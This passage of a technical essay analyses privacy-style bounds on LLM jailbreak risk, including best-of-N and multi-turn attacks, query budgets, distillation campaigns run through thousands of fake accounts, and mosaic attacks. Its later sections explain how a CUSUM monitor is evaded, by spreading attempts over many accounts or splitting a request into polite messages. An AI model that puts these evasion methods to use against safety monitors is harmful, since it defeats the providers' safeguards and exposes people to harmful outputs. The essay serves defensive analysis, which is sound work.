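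Selecting the best run with little privacy loss takes many more runs than ordinary repetition. If a run succeeds half the time, 20 ordinary runs all fail about once in a million times. Liu and Talwar's random-stopping procedure needs about a million runs on average for the same reliability. Talwar proves in *Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* that if a general method increases the privacy loss by only a constant factor, its number of runs must grow as a power of 1/(failure probability), instead of its logarithm. An intermediate choice is to repeat the random-stopping procedure twice and keep the better result, which has a privacy loss of 6ε and takes on the order of 2,000 runs.

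Liu and Talwar's 3ε privacy bound doesn't apply to best-of-N attacks, because it assumes that an adversary sees only the final output. A jailbreak attacker sees every answer, including the refusals, and decides when to stop. The results of Papernot and Steinke also cover only searches that don't adapt to earlier results, while an attacker can rewrite the prompt after each refusal. Talwar's lower bound doesn't slow an attacker down either, since an attacker has no privacy to preserve and can simply repeat queries.

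Private selection can also satisfy its privacy guarantee without being safe. Suppose the score measures how harmful an answer is, each run has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the procedure makes 1,000 runs on average. It then returns a harmful answer 91% of the time while still meeting the 3ε limit, which only requires that neighboring inputs give similar output probabilities.

The theorem gives a valid jailbreak bound for an attacker who resends one prompt and stops after a random number of attempts. With p₀ = one in a million, ε = 1 and 1,000 attempts on average, the reference prompt would yield a harmful answer in about 0.1% of runs. Multiplying by e³ gives a limit of 2%. This is much better than composition, which gives no limit, but applying q to each attempt gives a tighter limit of 0.27% for the same attacker.

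Private selection is more useful to a service that drafts several answers about a confidential document and shows only the best. If the number of drafts is random and hidden, each query has a privacy loss of 3ε however many drafts there are. The losses from separate queries still compose.

### Composition across the turns of a conversation

Attempts within one conversation aren't separate, because the model reads the earlier turns along with the newest message. Some attacks start with innocent questions and escalate. The limit on each attempt must therefore hold for every conversation the attacker could have built up.

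Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They represent the conversation so far as a point in a space, part of which counts as safe. At each turn, the attacker may send any message within a few character edits of a reference message. Let s be the lowest chance, over all safe points and permitted messages, that the next point is also safe. Then the conversation stays safe for N turns with probability at least s^N.

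The proof is the same as the one above for adaptive attackers, with s in place of 1 − q. It composes failure probabilities and doesn't involve privacy losses. With s = 95%, the guarantee falls to 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

The paper tries to improve on s^N with two assumptions. The first is that conversations fall into *modes*, clusters of similar states, and that a turn is very likely to be safe within a mode but less likely to be safe when the conversation changes mode. In the paper's example, a turn is safe with probability 98% within a mode and 70% at a change of mode. Twenty turns with three changes are then all safe with probability at least 24%, compared with 12% for s^N at s = 90%. The improvement depends on the small number of changes. An attacker who could force a change at every turn would reduce the guarantee to 0.08%.

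The other assumption, *safety persistence*, is that with probability at least β the next state is safe and keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of β^N. The paper presents this bound as an improvement when β is larger than s, but under its definitions β is at most s, because persistence requires the next state to meet the distance condition as well as be safe, for every safe state and every permitted message. For Llama 2 the paper reports 0.79 for β and 0.78 for s, a difference that must come from how it estimated them.

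The table shows the resulting bounds on the chance that a conversation stays safe, and the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe under an escalating attack.

| Model | Turns | s^N | Bound using modes and persistence | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 18% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
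| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

The paper's figures for the combined bound are also inconsistent with its formula. The formula multiplies the modes-only bound by an extra factor of β for each change of mode, so the combined bound can never exceed the modes-only bound. For Llama 2 at five turns, however, the paper reports 36% for the combined bound and 34% for modes alone. The s^N column is based on the soundest theorem, but its values still depend on how well 100 samples per mode can find the worst state and message.

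Liu and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight when modes don't overlap. They construct a hypothetical system in which each turn is independently safe with exactly the minimum probability its mode allows. This system stays safe no more often than the bound guarantees, so no better bound can hold for all systems with the same numbers, though a particular language model may be much safer. A similar construction without modes shows that s^N can be exact. The per-attempt bound for jailbreaks is tight in the same sense, because a system in which each attempt succeeds independently with probability q would reach it.

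The certificate covers up to five character edits per message, but the escalating attack changes what the conversation is about. Liu and colleagues say the measured figures confirm that the bounds hold in practice. The figures are weak evidence for this, because the attack followed fixed, hand-written templates and didn't adapt to the model's replies. Their own paper cites X-Teaming, an attack that succeeded 96–98% of the time against leading models, which would put safety below the 32% in the table for GPT-4o after ten turns.

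## Can a limit on queries preserve the guarantee?

A provider that can't make a defense perfect can still limit how often an attacker may try it. To set the limit, the provider needs an upper bound q on the chance that one attempt succeeds, and a ceiling R on the total risk it will accept. The per-attempt bound 1 − (1 − q)^N stays below R as long as N is at most

ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − q)

If the reference prompt succeeds once in a million times and ε = 1, q is 2.7 in a million, so a 1% ceiling allows about 3,700 attempts. The table also includes the SmoothLLM vote from the earlier example, which fails 0.64% of the time.

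| Limit on one attempt (q) | Attempts allowed, R = 1% | Attempts allowed, R = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 in a million | about 3,700 | about 38,800 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,053 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 |
| 0.64% | 1 | 16 |
| 5% | 0 | 2 |

The limit of 3,700 attempts applies to the attacker's total across all accounts. If the attacker has 1,000 accounts, the provider can allow at most three attempts on each. If it allowed 3,700 on each, the bound on the attacker's chance of success would rise from 1% to 99.996%.

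For hidden text, Gaussian composition sets the query limit. If each reply has μ = 0.1 and the provider accepts a total μ of 1, it can answer (1 / 0.1)² = 100 queries. Doubling the noise on each reply quadruples this limit, whereas halving q only doubles the number of jailbreak attempts the provider can allow.

### Filters and odometers

These limits are simple because every query weakens the guarantee by the same amount and the provider fixes the number of queries in advance. In practice, an analyst or attacker may use earlier answers to decide what to ask next, how precise an answer to request and when to stop. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that the usual composition theorems don't cover this, because they let an attacker choose each question adaptively only if the number of queries and the privacy parameters are fixed beforehand.

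For example, a program might keep asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. It could run for any length of time, so no ε fixed in advance describes its privacy loss. Counting the queries once the program stops and applying the advanced composition theorem to that number can understate the loss, because the theorem only bounds the chance of a large loss after a number of queries fixed in advance. Similarly, in 100 tosses of a fair coin, heads outnumber tails by more than 20 only about 2% of the time. That margin is twice the square root of the number of tosses, and someone who can toss for as long as they like will eventually see a lead larger than that and can stop there.

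Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A *privacy filter* has a preset budget for total privacy loss. Before each query, it checks whether the total including that query would stay within the budget, and it stops the process if not. A *privacy odometer* works without a preset budget and gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far after each query. With high probability, all of these bounds hold at once.

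Adding up the values of ε gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. The slower, square-root growth of advanced composition is harder to keep, but Rogers and colleagues built a filter whose bound grows at that rate, though with larger constants. They also proved that an odometer's bound must sometimes be looser than a filter's, by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the database.

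The filter is easy to run for Gaussian noise. The combined μ is the square root of the summed squares (*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, 2026), so the provider can keep a running total of μ² and compare it with the budget. With a budget of 1, fifty queries at μ = 0.1 use 0.5. Twelve queries answered more precisely, at μ = 0.2, use another 0.48, which leaves room for two more queries at 0.1.

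According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), Gaussian privacy is the only case of f-differential privacy with accurate bounds when attackers choose the parameters adaptively. The paper's own approximate filter, which relies on many small losses adding up to a bell curve, underestimates the loss at realistic settings. Filters based on Rényi divergence require the operator to choose the order of the divergence before the first query, and it can't be optimized later, according to *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026).

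A filter for jailbreak risk can be much simpler. If the provider has a valid upper limit q on each attempt's chance of success, it can add these limits up and stop before the sum passes R. The chance of any success is then at most R, even if the attacker chooses riskier prompts after seeing earlier answers. A borderline prompt could count a hundred times as much toward R as an ordinary one. But the provider needs a valid q for each prompt, and no published defense provides one for open-ended text.

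Working software already includes both tools. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that tracks privacy loss while a program runs. If an analyst requests two noisy counts of the rows in a file, each at ε = 1, the odometer reads 2 for that file. The library keeps a separate total for each data source. But it is designed for honest programmers who make mistakes, and someone who wanted to get around it could read the data directly.

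### A million queries under PAC privacy

A budget is only practical if each query uses very little of it. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) designed a service that can answer a million queries from a classifier while revealing almost nothing about who is in its training data. PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy assumes that the secret was drawn from a known distribution, and limits how much the answers improve an attacker's guess about the secret. The service does this by limiting the mutual information between the secret and the answers.

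The service works as follows:

1. It draws 128 overlapping subsets of the data, with every record in exactly half of them, and trains a classifier on each. It picks one subset at random as the secret.
2. For each query, all 128 classifiers give a label. The service adds noise to the secret classifier's label, and adds more when the 128 disagree more. It then returns the label with the highest noisy score.
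3. It calculates how likely each subset now looks to someone who has seen all the answers. When it measures disagreement for the next query, it weights the classifiers by these probabilities.

Zhu and colleagues contributed the third step. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the secret down to two subsets, then asks about an image on which only the two corresponding classifiers disagree. If the service still weighted all 128 equally, the disagreement would look small and the service would add too little noise. With updated weights, the total mutual information is at most the sum of the individual queries' limits, even if the attacker chooses every query adaptively. Earlier methods either had a bound that grew with the square of the number of queries or needed enough noise for the worst possible distribution of the secret.

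At the strictest setting, each query may reveal at most 2^(−32) nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An attacker trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training set would be right 50% of the time by guessing, at most 50.11% of the time after 10,000 queries, and at most 51.08% after a million. As long as the attacker's maximum lead over guessing is small, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. The service could answer about 477 million queries before the maximum success rate reached 73.1%, which is what differential privacy allows at ε = 1.

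The noise lowers accuracy more when the classifiers disagree more often. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.8% without noise to 87.8% at the strictest setting. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 77.8% to 56.1%. When all 128 classifiers agree, their answer gives no information about which one the service is using, so it needs no noise. If even one disagrees, the noise at this setting is so large that the choice between the disputed labels is close to random. The small average loss in accuracy therefore comes entirely from the difficult queries.

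Zhu and colleagues also attacked the service with the best possible rule for interpreting its answers. At the strictest setting, the attack did no better than guessing, even after a million queries. At a limit of 2^(−12) per query, it correctly identified every record's membership after 600,000 queries. The test queries were random training images, so an attacker who chose more revealing ones might need fewer.

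The guarantee protects the secret choice of training data. It doesn't stop a model from giving a harmful answer, and it doesn't cover a system prompt or a document that someone adds later. Zhu and colleagues tested only classifiers and left longer text from language models to future work.

A query limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the classifier's abilities. Zhu and colleagues used 210,000 of the noisy answers to train a student model, which reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the noisy service itself. They propose using the student to keep serving users after the budget runs out. It can answer unlimited queries because post-processing the noisy answers reveals nothing further about the original training data. But a customer could train a similar student from the same answers.

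### Whose queries share a budget?

The PAC-private service has one secret and one set of probabilities, so every query from every user counts toward the same budget. Queries about any confidential document also count toward one budget, because a separate budget for each user preserves the guarantee only if users never pool their answers. If each user may reach a total μ of 1, ten users who pool their answers reach 3.16 and can tell two equally likely values apart 94% of the time.

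For jailbreaks, whether to give each attacker a separate budget or share one across attackers depends on which risk the provider wants to limit. Capping each attacker's chance of success at 1% still allows a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attackers succeeds. That may be acceptable for insults, but for instructions that would be dangerous once anyone had them, the provider would need one budget for all attempts to get the same information.

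A query limit for each topic requires a way to decide which prompts belong to that topic. Attackers can get around a narrow definition by rewording their prompts, while a broad one lets ordinary users, such as a chemistry class, use up the limit. A single limit for the whole service would avoid this problem, but a busy service would reach 3,700 queries almost immediately.

Shared budgets also let attackers deny service to others. If a document has a budget of 100 queries, anyone who asks 100 questions about it locks everyone else out. A provider can reduce this risk by setting individual limits within the shared one, such as ten queries for each of ten users, so that no single user can exhaust the budget and all ten together can't exceed it. The provider can also reuse earlier noisy answers without further loss of privacy, as RootGuard does with its fixed noisy values. Neither measure helps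 much if one person can open ten accounts.

### One actor, thousands of accounts

The best evidence on this comes from campaigns to distill a competitor's model by collecting its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

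A later campaign was larger. According to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 台灣產經新聞網, Anthropic told two US senators in June 2026 that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many ordinary users exceed. A daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped those users.

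These are Anthropic's own accusations against competitors. Distillers mostly want large numbers of ordinary answers, but an attacker seeking one harmful answer could rent the same kind of network. With 20,000 accounts and one attempt per account, the bound on the chance of success is 5.3% at q = 2.7 in a million, above the 1% ceiling. The bound rises to 99.6% with 100 attempts per account.

Providers therefore look for signs that accounts are linked. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. Careful operators are harder to identify this way, and Moonshot's use of several types of account made its campaign harder to recognize. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, describes another coordinated attempt, this one to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's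 models write before answering. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, nearly three months before it published the report.

Enforcement seems to be improving. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is a large gain against distillation, where the value of the data depends on its volume, but it would help less against repeated jailbreak attempts. If a 99% cut reduced 16 million attempts to 160,000, the bound on the chance of at least one success would still be 35%.

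Banning accounts is a standard response, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists it as how the company cuts off people who misuse Claude. But the person using an account may not own it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the password that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their queries would have counted against the victim's limit, and a ban would also have cut off the victim.

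A provider that can't reliably count an attacker's queries may do better to make each attempt less likely to succeed. For example, it could add copies to a majority vote on prompts where a single copy is usually safe.

### Detecting repeated and related prompts

A provider can also link accounts by the similarity of their prompts. In Anthropic's example, a request for data analysis looked harmless on its own, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic uses classifiers and behavioral fingerprints to find these patterns, but hasn't published how often they miss a campaign or flag an honest customer.

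Jailbreak attempts are harder to detect. A best-of-N attack can succeed within a few hundred attempts, and exact matching would miss them because the attacker alters each prompt at random. A detector would have to compare the prompts' meanings, and would then also group prompts from many honest users who ask about the same subject.

A *mosaic attack* doesn't repeat queries. The attacker splits a harmful goal into questions that are each harmless on their own, then combines the answers. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a defense can't always stop these attacks by looking at a fixed number of recent prompts. Suppose the same final question is useful to an honest user and completes a harmful set of answers for an attacker. If the earlier questions that distinguish the two users are too old for the defense to see, it can't tell them apart, so it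 must refuse both or risk helping the attacker.

La Malfa and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a running summary of the whole conversation can solve this. In the worst case, the number of possible states the summary needs grows exponentially, though their worst-case example is easy to learn from labeled data. Their theory treats coordinated attackers as one, so the summary would have to cover all of their accounts. Separate summaries for each account would miss a mosaic spread across several.

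Best-of-N attacks need much less memory, because nearly every attempt is recognizably a harmful request. A count of suspicious prompts may be enough.

### When a monitor's drift assumption fails

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard way to turn a series of weak warnings into an alarm. Each message i gets a score ℓ_i, the logarithm of how much more likely that message's features are in an attack than in ordinary use. The monitor adds the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

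G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i)

It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. Under certain conditions, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects a change faster in the worst case. One condition is that the *drift*, the average score per message, is negative in ordinary use and positive during an attack.

Suppose a classifier flags half of an attacker's prompts and 1% of other people's. Each flag then adds ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9 to an account's score, and each message without a flag adds ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ −0.7. The score changes by an average of about +1.6 per message for the attacker and −0.6 for everyone else. With a threshold of 9, three flags close together trigger an alarm, which takes the attacker about six attempts on average. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts can make two attempts on each, or 2,000 in total, without triggering an alarm.

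The drift can also disappear within a single account. In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on attacks that spread a harmful request over four polite messages. They predicted that no single message would look harmful enough to raise the monitor's running total. Of 6,000 conversations with six open models, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of these (12.1%). The alarm rate was slightly higher in the conversations without a successful jailbreak, at 523 of 3,474 (15.1%).

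The monitor also flagged conversations most often where attacks succeeded less often. It flagged 26.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 4, where attacks succeeded 21% of the time, but only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, where they succeeded 75.7% of the time.

The misses are strong evidence against this monitor, but it differs slightly from the published one. The framework that Pratap and colleagues audited doesn't specify how to add up the evidence, so they supplied the CUSUM rule. The original monitor stopped 93% of the attacks in its own benchmark, where the individual messages were more suspicious. Four messages also give a cumulative rule little time to accumulate evidence. The published totals combine conversations scored by a keyword scorer with an equal number scored by a language model, so one scorer may have done much better than the other.

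The 15.1% isn't a good estimate of how often the monitor would interrupt honest users either. Pratap and colleagues call these conversations clean because no jailbreak succeeded, but they came from the same set of attacks. An alarm on a failed attack may be correct. If alarms ended conversations, the monitor may also have stopped some of these attacks.

### Honest users who try again

Honest users also repeat queries to correct typos, get a better answer, or rephrase a question that the model wrongly refused. Stronger safety training can make such refusals more common. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose, gets a refusal and rephrases the question three times will register on a CUSUM monitor much like a best-of-N attacker. The 1% flag rate in the example above is an average over all messages, so it is a poor guide to the rate for someone whose question keeps being flagged.

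Attackers are rare, so banning accounts after a single alarm would mainly punish honest users, even with an accurate monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but also flags 1% of other conversations, only about one flagged conversation in eleven is an attack. A provider could instead respond to early alarms by slowing replies, adding copies to the vote or sending the conversation to a stricter classifier, and ban only accounts with several independent signs of abuse.

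A strict limit on total risk leaves less room for such leniency. If q = 0.1% and the ceiling is 1%, the provider can allow ten attempts, and a user whose question was wrongly refused could use half of them in one sitting. Counting only the prompts that a classifier flags would spare most users, but the guarantee would then also depend on how many harmful prompts the classifier misses.
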